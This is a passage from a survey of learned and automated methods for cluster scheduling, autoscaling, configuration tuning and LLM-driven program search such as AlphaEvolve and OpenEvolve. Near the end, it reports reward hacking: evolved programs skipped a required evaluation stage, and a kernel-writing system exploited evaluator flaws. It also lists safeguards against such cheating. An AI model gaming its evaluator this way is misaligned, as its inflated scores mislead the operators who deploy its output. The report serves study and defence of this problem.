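AWARE uses a second neural network, the meta-learner, to adapt to a new application. The meta-learner condenses the 20 episodes with the highest rewards so far on that application into a list of 64 numbers. Applications that respond similarly to extra resources, or have similar traffic patterns, get similar lists. The autoscaler takes the list as an extra input, so it can start from what worked for similar applications and then fine-tune. Qiu and colleagues trained the meta-learner on 800 applications and tested it on 200 others. AWARE adapted 5.5 times faster than FIRM's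 method, which copies the parameters learned on one application to the next.

During early training, the Kubernetes autoscalers control the application. AWARE records the states, the autoscalers' actions and the resulting rewards, and the learner trains on these records without affecting the live system. The learner takes control once its reward reaches a threshold, which Qiu and colleagues set at 130 per episode, about what the Kubernetes rules achieved. It continues learning online until its rewards are high and steady enough. AWARE then freezes the policy. If rewards later fall or fluctuate too much, training restarts, and the application's owner can return control to the Kubernetes autoscalers in the meantime.

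AWARE starts with the rules in control, and during training it missed service targets about one-seventeenth as often as the same learner did without them. However, records of a rule's behaviour show only the actions the rule took, and a learner trained on them can badly misjudge other actions. AWARE therefore keeps offline training close to the recorded actions. The reward threshold for handing control to the learner also has to be set carefully. When Qiu and colleagues raised it above the reward the rules could achieve, the learner never took over.

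AWARE helps most with the drawbacks of exploration and with changing workloads, but it still needs new training for an application unlike any in its training set. Its main reported gains are measured against other learned autoscalers, so they do not show how much it improves on the Kubernetes rules after training.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

Operators' reluctance to use learned policies has a common explanation, which is that such policies cope badly with late data and shifting workloads. Khilji and colleagues tested whether the published systems support it. They took DeepRM, Decima and an autoscaler that Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini published in 2019, and subjected each to three disturbances:

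- **Delayed telemetry**, with a lag based on measurements from Google's Borg. For the autoscaler it was ten seconds.
- **A heavier tail**, meaning more of the rare, very large jobs that production traces contain.
- **Adversarial readings**, small errors chosen to push the learned policy towards a wrong action. The comparator, the conventional method it competed against, still saw the true state.

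Khilji and colleagues predicted, in each of nine comparisons, that disturbances would degrade the learned policy more than its comparator. They fixed the comparators, the sizes of the disturbances and the statistical tests before running any disturbed trial. They tested each prediction with 30 paired runs, in which both methods faced the same workload.

The table shows the comparator's score minus the learned policy's. All the scores are costs or delays, so a positive number means the learned policy did better. Each system has its own units, and the undisturbed result for Decima is a percentage.

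| Condition | DeepRM, slowdown | Decima, completion time | 2019 autoscaler, cost, against its bundled rule | 2019 autoscaler, cost, against a Kubernetes-style rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | +24.5 | +3.0% | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Delayed telemetry | +195.7 | +716,396 | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavier tail | +91.8 | +8,044 | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Adversarial readings | +23.6 | +2,001 | −91.0 | −36.8 |

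Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two correct ones were about the 2019 autoscaler, which was already losing to its bundled rule without any disturbance. The scoring also favoured the learned policies, because a prediction counted as correct only if the comparator beat the learned policy. DeepRM lost part of its lead under adversarial readings, for example, but the prediction still counted as a failure.

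Khilji and colleagues traced much of the learned policies' apparent strength to the comparators and the test procedure, so they do not conclude that the policies are robust. The clearest case is the autoscaler under delay. The rule bundled with its simulator has no protection against stale readings, so it swung between the minimum and maximum number of replicas, and utilisation repeatedly reached about three times capacity. When they replaced it with an equivalent of the Kubernetes rule, including the tolerance band and the five-minute stabilisation window, the learned policy's advantage fell from 965 cost units to 23. The Kubernetes-style rule did better than the learned policy under the other three conditions. Across eight settings of that rule, the learned policy kept a lead under delay in only three, all of them cautious, and its largest lead was 62 units.

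Without disturbance, the learned autoscaler changed its configuration about 1,500 times per test window, compared with 56 for the bundled rule. This is a practical drawback, but the cost score barely reflected it because changes had a weight of only 1%.

DeepRM's advantage under delay depended partly on how the test handled outdated decisions. When the action chosen by the scheduler it was compared with no longer fitted the current state, the test made that scheduler do nothing, which happened in 68.6% of steps. Letting that scheduler run the first job that fitted instead reduced DeepRM's advantage by about 63%. Adversarial readings changed DeepRM's preferred action in about 70% of states but barely affected the overall result. Khilji and colleagues suspected this was because many actions were nearly interchangeable, but an experiment with fewer available actions did not support that explanation,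 and the cause remains unknown.

Decima's lead under delay was more convincing, but at one smaller delay setting the comparator did better in 24 of 30 runs. Khilji and colleagues also tested Decima against a scheduler that favours the job with the least work left, which they considered a stronger comparator. Decima beat it by a wider margin than it had beaten the original comparator under every disturbance, so this was not really a harder test.

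The larger problem with Decima is that outsiders cannot check its best-known result, a 21% improvement over tuned heuristics on a live Spark cluster. The released code contains a simulator and two simple schedulers for comparison, one that divides the cluster into fixed shares and one that runs jobs in order of arrival. In the re-evaluation, Decima beat the stronger of these, the fixed shares, by 3.0%. This does not refute the 21% figure, because the two results measure different things. The re-evaluation also trained Decima for the released code's full budget of 10,000 epochs, while Mao and colleagues reported at least 50,000 iterations. If an epoch is the same as an iteration, the new copy had much less training.

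Khilji and colleagues ran their own tests in the same simplified simulators, so the tests cannot show how any of the three systems would perform in a real data centre. But comparing methods in the same simulator can still show that a baseline is weak. Khilji and colleagues partly blame weak baselines on publication incentives, saying that reviewers reward improvements over whatever baseline is convenient, even one that no operator would use.

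### Use in production

Qiu and colleagues tested AWARE on 11 servers with 1,000 generated applications and recorded traffic from Microsoft's cloud. They describe no deployment that served real customers, so their work does not show that operators use reinforcement learning at scale.

Google's Autopilot is a harder case, because by 2020 it managed nearly half of Google's usage. Qiu and colleagues say it uses multi-armed bandits, which they call "the simplest version of RL". A bandit method repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, but it does not model how its choices affect later states. Khilji and colleagues classify Autopilot as a heuristic with machine learning added, which fits better because Autopilot learns mostly from recorded usage and seldom by trial. However, the claim is false under the broader definition, which would count Autopilot's bandits as RL.

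Two more recent production systems also use methods other than reinforcement learning. ByteDance's HeteroScale, described in 2025, applies a proportional rule, and the Meta autoscaler described in 2026 forecasts load with linear regression. These examples are consistent with the claim by Khilji and colleagues but don't prove it, because they come only from companies that chose to publish. Khilji and colleagues did not survey operators. For current practice, they cite the Borg and Autopilot papers and two reviews of autoscaling from 2014 and 2018. Their claim is plausible for policies like DeepRM's or Decima's, but the evidence for it is thin and partly old.

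They also suggest an economic reason for the reluctance. The most credible results for learned policies are in load balancing and simple scaling, where conventional rules already work well, so the gain rarely covers the cost of running a learned component. Placing jobs across many machines offers more room for improvement, but bad placements are harder to reverse.

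## Finding good settings with few trials

Decima learned from tens of thousands of simulated runs, but many decisions allow far fewer trials. To find out which cloud machines run a nightly job most cheaply, an engineer has to rent some and run the job. A laboratory comparing two learning rates for a neural network has to train the network twice. Bayesian optimisation makes the most of a budget of ten trials, or a few hundred, by choosing carefully which setting to try next. Successive halving starts many trials and stops the weak ones early.

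### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next trial

Let x be a list of settings, such as the type and number of machines, and C(x) the unknown cost of running with them. The search repeats four steps:

1. Fit a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the result of an expensive trial, to the results so far.
2. Use its predictions to score every untried setting.
3. Run the setting with the highest score.
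4. Add the result to the data and start again, until the budget runs out or the best score is too low to justify another trial.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that the more alike two settings are, the more strongly their costs are correlated. It uses past trials to calculate a predicted cost μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each setting x. The standard deviation is small near settings already tried and large far from them.

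A common score is expected improvement. If m is the lowest cost found so far, a trial at x saves m − C(x) when it beats m, and nothing otherwise. The average saving under the surrogate's predictions is

EI(x) = (m − μ(x)) Φ(Z) + σ(x) φ(Z), where Z = (m − μ(x)) / σ(x).

Φ(Z) is the probability that the setting beats m, and φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The first term rewards settings with a low predicted cost. The second rewards uncertainty, because a setting whose cost is uncertain might be much cheaper than predicted.

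Suppose the best setting so far costs $100. The surrogate predicts $95 for setting A, with a standard deviation of $2, and $102 for setting B, with a standard deviation of $20. Expected improvement is $5.00 for A and $7.02 for B, so the search tries B next, even though B's predicted cost is above the current best. Sellers who experiment with prices face a similar trade-off.

### CherryPick and the choice of cloud machines

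Alipourfard, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *CherryPick*, used this method to choose machines for data-processing jobs that run again and again, so that later runs repay the cost of the search. Their tool describes each configuration by seven features, including the number of machines, memory per core and disk speed. The cost is

C(x) = P(x) × T(x),

where P is the rental price per unit of time and T the running time, which must not exceed a limit. CherryPick multiplies expected improvement by the probability that the job finishes within the limit. This makes slow trials less likely but does not rule them out, so a search on a live service needs stricter safeguards.

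CherryPick starts with three configurations spread across the range of options. It stops once it has tried at least six and expected improvement has fallen below 10%.

Alipourfard and colleagues ran five jobs on 66 configurations of Amazon's cloud to find the cheapest configuration for each job. They then ran CherryPick 20 times per job from different starting points. Depending on the job, it found the cheapest configuration in 45–90% of searches, and its median choice cost at most 5% more than the cheapest. But for a clustering job, the 90th-percentile choice cost 38% more than the cheapest. Lowering the stopping threshold below 3% reduced that 38% to 1% but made the search 26% more expensive.

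Trying all 66 configurations cost six to nine times as much as CherryPick's search. Over 100 runs of a sorting job, the total bill, including the search, was $630 with exhaustive testing and $195 with CherryPick. Random search needed about four times CherryPick's budget to match its median result, and by then it had tried nearly every configuration. The test shows a clear saving, but the search space was small.

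The surrogate also helped when a trial failed. Alipourfard and colleagues compared CherryPick with a simpler search that changes one feature at a time. On a database job, the best family of machines crashed in large clusters. If the simpler search hit that crash early, it never tried that family again. In unlucky runs, it ended with configurations 56–78% more expensive than the best on three of the five jobs.

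### Tuners in use in 2025 and 2026

Google's general-purpose tuner, Vizier, had tuned more than 70 million objectives by 2024, according to Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm*. Its default method also uses a Gaussian process, but scores settings by an upper confidence bound. When the goal is to maximise a result, the score is

μ(x) + 1.8 σ(x),

so a larger multiplier means more exploration. Before fitting the surrogate, Vizier compresses very bad results so that they do not dominate it. It records a failed trial as a result well below the worst one measured, which steers the search away from that region. When several trials run at once, it lowers σ near the unfinished ones to avoid proposing almost the same setting twice.

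*Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google regularly uses Vizier to tune the settings of Borg's scheduler. Google also sells Vizier to outside customers. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Vizier overview*, last updated in September 2025, recommends it for any system whose settings are expensive to evaluate.

Researchers now apply such tuners to the engines that serve language models. These engines have dozens of settings that interact, such as memory limits and the number of requests to process together. *Koi* (2026) describes one tuner, SCOOT, that uses Bayesian optimisation and learns which combinations are invalid. In pilots for *AutoTuneBench* (2026), the best settings raised throughput over the defaults by 28% on the engine SGLang but by only 1% on vLLM. *InferenceBench* (2026) calls vLLM's defaults a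 strong configuration, which leaves a tuner less room to improve on them.

Language-model agents increasingly run this loop: they propose a change, measure its effect and decide whether to keep it. *InferenceBench* tests such agents and compares them with two-hour conventional searches.

### Google's regression language model

Vizier's Gaussian process needs its inputs in a table with fixed columns. The state of a Borg cell does not fit such a table because its lists of jobs and machine types vary in length and new types keep appearing. Akhauri and colleagues wrote the state as text instead and trained a small, 60-million-parameter language model to predict a number from it.

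The number measures efficiency in millions of instructions per second per Google Computing Unit, which is roughly the work done per unit of computing resource used. Google can calculate it for a proposed scheduler setting by simulating Borg, but each result takes 1 to 18 hours. The model learns from logged results and predicts new ones with negligible computation.

The model's input lists the cell's name, the time, the scheduler's settings, the machines and the performance of each job on each type of machine. The most important features come first because a full description averages about 270,000 characters, far more than fits within the model's limit of about 2,000 tokens. The model outputs a number as separate tokens. For example, the tokens for a plus sign, 7, 2, 5 and "times 10⁻¹" represent 72.5. A tuner can sample several outputs for the same input and use their spread to estimate the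 uncertainty that Bayesian optimisation needs.

Akhauri and colleagues measured how well the model ordered unseen results using rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering. It averaged 0.9 and reached 0.99 on the most predictable cell. After training on about a million examples from eight sets, the model scored 0.86 on the data with the widest spread of results. Training it on a further 512 examples from an unfamiliar cell was enough to reach similar accuracy on that cell, while a model trained only on those 512 did much worse.

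The model's mean squared error was about a hundredth of the lowest error possible for any method given only the scheduler's settings. This suggests that efficiency depends largely on the state of the cell, which a tuner cannot choose. A tuner has to rank different settings for one cell at one moment, and a correlation across many states does not show how well the model ranks them. The experiments tested only prediction, so they do not show that tuning with the model saves machines.

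### Successive halving and Hyperband

The early results of a training run give some indication of its final quality. Successive halving uses them to choose which runs to continue. Suppose a laboratory wants to compare 16 settings, with one GPU per run and 16 hours for a full run. It trains all of them for an hour, keeps the better half, and halves the number again after two, four and eight hours of training.

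| Runs still training | Trained up to | Additional GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 hour | 16 |
| 8 | 2 hours | 8 |
| 4 | 4 hours | 8 |
| 2 | 8 hours | 8 |
| 1 | 16 hours | 8 |

The total is 48 GPU-hours, compared with 256 for training all 16 runs fully. Keeping it to 48 requires checkpoints, which are saved copies that a run can resume from. If each surviving run had to start again at every stage, the total would be 80 GPU-hours.

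The method fails when early results predict final results poorly. A run with a low learning rate may be in the worse half after one hour, even if it would be the best after sixteen, and the first cut would remove it permanently. A longer first stage reduces this risk, but the same budget then covers fewer runs.

*Hyperband* (2016) avoids having to choose one starting point by running successive halving several times, with different first stages. Each round, called a bracket, draws new settings at random. Let R be the longest training time and η the factor by which each stage cuts the number of runs. As *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) sets out, bracket s starts with

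(k + 1) ηˢ / (s + 1) runs, rounded up, each trained for R/ηˢ,

where k is the number of the bracket with the shortest first stage. *Hyperband* uses η = 3 by default. With η = 2 and R = 16 hours, as in the example above, k is 4 and the brackets are:

| Bracket | Starting runs | First cut after | GPU-hours with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1 hour | 48 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 hours | 46 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 hours | 48 |
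| 1 | 5 | 8 hours | 56 |
| 0 | 5 | no cut | 80 |

Hyperband tries 43 settings in 278 GPU-hours, nearly six times as many GPU-hours as the first bracket uses alone. A setting that starts slowly escapes early cuts only if it happens to be in one of the later brackets. *DEHB* (2021) explains that, however misleading the early results are, Hyperband is mathematically guaranteed to be at most a constant factor slower than random search. On long searches it can still do worse than Bayesian optimisation, because it keeps drawing settings at random instead of using earlier results. *DEHB* therefore combines Hyperband with an evolutionary search, which builds new settings from good earlier ones.

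### Noisy trials

Shared cloud machines give different measurements for the same setting, and a surrogate can mistake this noise for an effect of the setting. In *TUNA*, Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis (2025) measured how much noise slows a search by tuning the PostgreSQL database on isolated machines and adding artificial noise to the results. They ran 100 searches at each noise level. With 5% noise, the search needed 100 trials to reach the performance it had reached in 40 without noise. With 10% noise, it was 4.35 times slower than without noise.

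Some settings also perform well on the test machine and badly elsewhere. Freischuetz and colleagues ran 30 searches on identically configured cloud machines, then tried the best setting from each search on ten new machines. Thirteen of the 30 settings were unstable, and some lost over 70% of their performance. The paper's abstract reports a higher proportion, with up to 63.3% of the selected settings liable to lose 30% or more.

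The researchers traced the fault to how PostgreSQL plans a query. It was choosing between two plans that it estimated to be about equally fast, but one took roughly a hundred times longer. Tiny differences between machines determined which plan it chose. The best of many noisy trials tends to look better than it is, but here even repeated tests on one machine could have missed the problem, because on some machines PostgreSQL always chose the fast plan.

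TUNA addresses this with a form of successive halving that tests better settings on more machines. It tests a new setting on one machine, promising settings on a few, and the best on ten. If the gap between a setting's highest and lowest results exceeds 30% of the average, TUNA halves the score it reports to the optimiser. Otherwise, it corrects the results for noise and reports the worst one.

On a production database workload from Microsoft, the settings TUNA found had 46.8% lower latency on average than those found by tuning on a single machine, and the standard deviation was 61.2% lower. TUNA used ten machines for as long as the single-machine method used one, so this comparison does not show the gain for equal machine-hours.

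### Settings that go stale

A search finds the best setting for the workload it tested. Alipourfard and colleagues checked whether that setting stays the best when the workload changes size. For the sorting job, the original choice of machines remained the cheapest at every size they tried, from half to one and a half times the original. For a regression job, 25% more data made the original choice cost 2.6 times as much as the new best, because the data no longer fitted in memory and the job had to read from disk.

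They recommend tuning on a somewhat larger workload than usual, and searching again when the actual cost rises well above the prediction, for instance to double it. Their measurements support using a larger workload for the regression job, since the machines chosen that way would have had enough memory. Searching again is easy to automate, but it happens only after the operator has overpaid, and it misses cases where costs stay the same while a cheaper option appears.

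Reusing past data can reduce the computation a new search needs. The regression language model adapted to unfamiliar cells after training on 512 examples, which takes minutes on one GPU. But simulating those examples from scratch would take Google between 512 and 9,216 hours of computation, so the saving depends on having suitable logs.

### When there are too many settings

Ten settings with three options each allow 59,049 combinations, and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. A few hundred trials cover little of that space, so the surrogate is uncertain nearly everywhere. An upper confidence bound favours uncertain points, so at first it spends trials on extreme values, where uncertainty is greatest, and twenty numerical settings have over a million combinations of extremes. Vizier therefore starts by confining new trials to a trust region around earlier ones, which it gradually expands. CherryPick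 instead simplified its features, for example by treating disks as only "fast" or "slow".

In *When to Use Which?*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how much the number of trials matters. They ran eight optimisers 30 times each on recorded performance data from 22 software systems with 2 to 42 settings. An optimiser counted as best on a system if no other did significantly better, so several could tie.

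With 100 trials, methods that use a surrogate generally did better than those that don't. After about 300, a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates good settings, overtook most of the surrogate methods. It was among the best on all 22 systems with 5,000 trials, and even random search was among the best on 18 with 3,000. A surrogate may therefore be unnecessary when it is practical to run thousands of trials.

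FLASH was the most consistent method up to 500 trials, ranking among the best on at least 19 systems throughout. Its surrogate is a simple decision tree, and it always tries the configuration with the best prediction, with no reward for uncertainty. This worked because in most of the systems, a search that kept making small improvements ended at a good configuration. The web server NGINX was an exception because it had many poor configurations that no single change could improve, and FLASH stalled among them until about 800 trials. The image-processing program Batik had the same number of settings as NGINX and a search space of similar size, yet FLASH did well on it from the start. The number of settings alone is therefore a poor guide to how many trials a search needs.

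These results leave out some of the difficulties of real tuning. Jiang and colleagues used averages or medians of repeated measurements, so noise hardly affected the search. The data for 13 of the systems did not cover every combination of settings, so they filled each gap with the result of the most similar measured combination. They also excluded standard Gaussian-process optimisers, which they regarded as designed mainly for continuous settings, so the comparison does not show how Vizier would have ranked.

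## Using language models to write scheduling algorithms

A tuner such as Vizier can change only the settings that engineers have exposed, so it can't fix a scheduler whose rule for ranking machines has the wrong form. Program search changes the rule itself. A language model proposes edits to the rule's code, an evaluator runs and scores each edited program, and promising programs become the starting points for further edits.

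### How program search works

The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. A user supplies a program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. Pick a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, and a few others as inspiration.
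2. Put them in a prompt together with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. Ask a language model for a change, usually in the form of a passage to find and the text to replace it with.
4. Apply the change and run the new program through the evaluator.
5. Add the program to the database if it looks promising.

The starting program can be crude, but it has to run. Google Cloud's developer guide, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, calls for code that already gives correct results and only needs to perform better.

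In 2025 AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many candidate programs quickly and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to add occasional better ones. It can test candidates in stages, so that only those that pass the easy tests go on to harder ones. Its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of candidates and an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so it can use about 100 hours of computation to evaluate a single candidate.

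If every round started from the highest-scoring program, the search would soon produce only variations on one idea. To avoid this, AlphaEvolve's database uses ideas from two older methods, island models and MAP-Elites. In an island model, several populations evolve separately and exchange programs only occasionally, so an early success in one cannot take over the rest. MAP-Elites groups programs by traits other than their score and keeps the best program in each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such traits. Suppose a 60-line scheduling rule scores 85 and the best rule under ten lines scores 80. MAP-Elites keeps both, because the short rule may be easier to improve.

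Novikov and colleagues tested how much the population of programs helps by giving the model the same initial program every time. The results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, but both were in mathematics, not scheduling.

### The rule AlphaEvolve wrote for Borg

An early version of AlphaEvolve rewrote a function that Google's scheduler, Borg, uses to rank the machines that could run a task. The function takes four numbers: the processor time and memory that the task needs, and the processor time and memory that are free on a machine. Let c be the share of the machine's free processor time that the task would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule is

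score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Borg prefers machines with higher scores, though it also weighs other objectives.

The terms m/c and c/m add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more the further apart they are. They penalise a placement that would use up one resource and strand the other. The terms c and m favour machines with plenty of room, but together they never exceed 2 if the task fits. In an invented case, a task needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory:

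| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Left after placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cores, 160 GB | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.20 | 36 cores, 144 GB |
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| 16 cores, 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.80 | −4.56 | 12 cores, 4 GB |

The last machine has twice as many free cores as the second, but it scores worse because placing the task there would leave 12 cores free with only 4 GB of memory.

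The search started from Borg's existing rule. A simulator scored each candidate on historical snapshots of the workloads and machines in Google's fleet. The new rule beat the existing one on recent data that the search had not used, and Google deployed it across the fleet. According to Novikov and colleagues, measurements after deployment confirmed the simulation, with the rule recovering on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Google DeepMind (2025) stated in May that the rule had been in production for over a year.

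The 0.7% figure comes from Google alone. The paper gives no margin of error and does not explain how Google separated the rule's effect from other changes in the fleet. Such effects can be hard to measure. Google's trials of lifetime-based placement, for example, had wide margins of error.

Google chose the evolved code over deep reinforcement learning, the approach behind DeepRM and Decima. Novikov and colleagues report that the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, but they give no figures for the comparison. The code is easier to interpret because an engineer can work out by hand how its formula ranks any two machines, which is impractical even with a small neural network like Decima's.

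The formula also cannot send a task to a machine without room for it, because Borg applies it only to machines that have passed the feasibility check. Vulcan, a research system, likewise limits the language model to writing a small scoring function. This restriction prevents invalid placements but not poor ones, and the model cannot make improvements that require changes elsewhere in the scheduler.

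### Balancing experts across GPUs

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, tried program search on a wider range of problems, covering 11 tasks in networking, databases and other computer systems. They mostly used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve's main ideas. Each search cost at most $20, and most took a few hours. These figures exclude the time researchers spent on prompts and evaluators, typically a few hours to a few days per task.

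One task was to balance load across GPUs in mixture-of-experts language models. In these models, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so GPUs that hold popular experts get more work. A load balancer copies the busy experts and redistributes them when the load changes. The search started from an open-source balancer by the AI company DeepSeek. This balancer assigns experts one by one to the least-loaded GPU and takes about 540 milliseconds, compared with 19.6 milliseconds for a private version from an unnamed AI laboratory.

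In five hours and for less than $10, OpenEvolve produced a balancer that runs in 3.7 milliseconds. Cheng and colleagues call it 5.0 times faster than the private version, although their summary table lists a twofold gain. The new program replaces slow loops with operations on whole arrays and assigns experts to GPUs in a zigzag order. For example, if eight experts have loads of 8 down to 1, the four heaviest go to GPUs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the next four go to GPUs 4, 3, 2 and 1, so each GPU has a total load of 9.

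All three balancers distributed the work equally well, with the average GPU doing about 66% as much as the busiest, so the only gain is in how long the balancer takes to run. The private version already used a zigzag, but its code was never public, so the language models probably did not copy it. The zigzag is a familiar idea, though, and sports leagues use it to set the order in which teams choose players.

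### Using spot capacity without missing a deadline

Spot machines typically cost 60–90% less than on-demand ones, but the provider can take them back at any time, and every switch to a new machine adds set-up time. Cheng and colleagues looked for a policy that finishes a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible.

The best published policy, Uniform Progress, compares a job's progress with a steady pace. A job that needs 10 hours of work within 20 hours should have done 5 hours of work after 10 hours. If the job is behind, the policy uses a spot machine if one is available and an on-demand machine otherwise. It therefore uses even spot machines that disappear almost at once, and the job can spend much of its time on set-up.

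The policy that OpenEvolve found tracks recent spot availability. If spot machines keep disappearing and there is time to spare, it waits for a more stable spot machine. When time runs short, it switches to on-demand machines. It met every deadline in the simulator, and its savings were on average 7% higher than those of Uniform Progress, and up to 16.7% higher on individual workloads. For example, if Uniform Progress cut a $100 bill to $60, savings 7% higher would cut it to $57.20. The search took five hours and cost less than $20.

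The search began with a simple greedy policy that uses spot machines until a deadline is at risk. Starting from Uniform Progress gave worse results because the search stayed too close to that policy.

Cheng and colleagues also extended the problem to several cloud regions, where prices and availability differ. They had no published policy to compare with, so they adapted Uniform Progress to look for spot machines in the current region first, then in the others in turn. OpenEvolve took an hour and less than $5 to find a policy that cost 26% less than this baseline on average over 106 recorded histories of spot availability. The new policy explores other regions only while the job is not urgent. The size of the saving is uncertain because the paper also reports it as roughly 30% and as 48%.

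### Reordering database transactions

A database can run a set of transactions faster if those that access the same data are far apart in the queue. The best known method, Shortest Makespan First, builds the order by repeatedly sampling a few waiting transactions and adding the one that increases the total running time least.

In the online version of the problem, the algorithm must work quickly, cannot revise the order later, and does not know in advance exactly what each transaction will read or write. Starting from a random order, OpenEvolve found Shortest Makespan First and nothing better. Cheng and colleagues think the language models had probably seen that method, which was already published, in training.

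The offline version lets the algorithm examine the whole batch and take longer. OpenEvolve found a new method, which sorts transactions by their number of writes, tries each one in every position, and then swaps pairs. It cut total running time by 34% compared with Shortest Makespan First, although the paper's summary table gives 20%. Part of the gain comes from the problem being easier, since Shortest Makespan First was designed for the stricter online conditions. The search took less than two hours and cost under $20.

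### Repeated runs with newer models

Different students ran the October experiments with different settings. In December, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten tasks more systematically in *Let the Barbarians In*. They used OpenEvolve and two other open-source frameworks, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and ran each combination three times for up to 100 rounds. In GEPA, a language model reflects in words on the results of earlier programs. ShinkaEvolve builds only on programs that give correct results.

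The headline results were stronger than in October. The new load balancer was 13 times faster than the private one, and the savings from spot machines in several regions were about 35% greater than the baseline's. The averages over three runs were more mixed, as these examples show (each task has its own units).

| Task | Better score | Human solution | OpenEvolve, GPT-5 | OpenEvolve, Gemini 3 | GEPA, GPT-5 | GEPA, Gemini 3 |
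|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert load balancing | Higher | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 |
| Spot machines, one region | Lower | 101.7 | 112.7 | 107.4 | 99.1 | 95.7 |
| Spot machines, several regions | Lower | 92.3 | 81.5 | 80.8 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| Offline transactions | Higher | 2,725 | 4,239 | 4,109 | 3,753 | 3,616 |

With both models, OpenEvolve's average result for spot machines in one region was worse than the published policy's. The October search had beaten that policy, but that search ran for 400 rounds instead of 100. Across all ten tasks, OpenEvolve's averages with either model beat the human solution on six, matched it on load balancing and fell short on three.

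An operator can run several searches and deploy only the best program, so a poor average result across searches may not matter if the chosen program also does well on new data.

### How the searches fail

For the October paper, Cheng and colleagues had a language model judge 420 search traces to estimate how often different failures occur.

- **Runtime errors** made up about a third. The program did not compile, did not fit the evaluator's interface, or used too much time or memory.
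- **Search failures** made up roughly half. The search settled on one approach too early, kept producing near-copies, or made contradictory changes. In a data-transfer task, it alternated between two ways of planning the network route.
- **Algorithm failures** made up the rest. The program ran but ignored a constraint, made only superficial changes, overfitted the test data, or engaged in reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator.

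The shares are approximate, because a language model can mistake an exploit for a real improvement. Algorithm failures are the smallest group but the most dangerous to an operator, because a program that overfits or exploits the evaluator can have the best score in the database, while a crash is obvious.

Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking when they evolved code to detect failures in groups of cooperating AI agents. Some candidate programs skipped a required stage of the evaluation and scored highly without doing the full task. In spot scheduling, the search overfitted when the evaluator tested policies on only one pattern of availability, producing policies that did worse on other patterns.

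A long search can also produce only superficial changes. In a task on compressing a language model's parameters, OpenEvolve ran for 12 hours but only adjusted the numbers in an existing formula, which a conventional tuner could have done.

The weights in a score can steer a search in the wrong direction too. In another task, OpenEvolve reordered tables so that successive prompts to a language model began with the same text, which lets the serving engine reuse earlier work. The score was

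0.5 × hit rate + 0.5 / (1 + runtime),

where the hit rate is the share of prompt text that the engine can reuse, and the runtime is the time spent on reordering. If the runtime is in seconds, cutting it from 1 to 0.5 adds as much to the score as raising the hit rate by about 17 percentage points. For a query that takes an hour, half a second is trivial, but a higher hit rate could save minutes. In the actual search, the hit rate stayed about the same while reordering became about three times faster. Cheng and colleagues had similar trouble deciding how much the load balancer's speed should count against the balance it achieves.

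Evaluator flaws have also led to false public claims. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia GPUs, and reported large speed-ups. Outside users found that some of the speed-ups came from flaws in the evaluator, and the company acknowledged the problem.

To make such failures less likely, Cheng and colleagues recommend that evaluators combine several measures, cover varied workloads and include tests designed to expose cheating. Google took some such precautions when it used AlphaEvolve to optimise kernels. AlphaEvolve could change how one kernel used to train Gemini divided up a matrix multiplication, but not the calculation itself. Google used half of the recorded matrix sizes to guide the search and the other half to test the result. For another kernel, AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code, which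 made errors more likely. An automatic check compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

### Simulators, real clusters and production

Shen and colleagues compare published results for language models that schedule work or configure training and serving. They separate the results by where the researchers measured them, as in these examples:

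| Measured in | System and what it decides | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Glia, which GPU answers a request | Sending requests to the least busy GPU | Average completion time 2.2 times shorter |
| Simulator | Glia, same decision | A policy that OpenEvolve found in the same simulator | Average completion time 1.6 times shorter |
| Real cluster | SchedMate, when and where training jobs run | Existing schedulers | Average completion time 1.24 times shorter |
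| Real cluster | OptiCo, how to split training across GPUs | The best configuration by experts | 1.8% more of the hardware's capacity in use |
| Production | AlphaEvolve, how Borg ranks machines | Borg's previous rule | 0.7% of fleet-wide resources recovered |

Most improvements on real clusters were between 1.02 and 1.79 times. AlphaEvolve is the only system in this part of the survey with a reported production deployment, so all the evidence from daily operation comes from one company's account.

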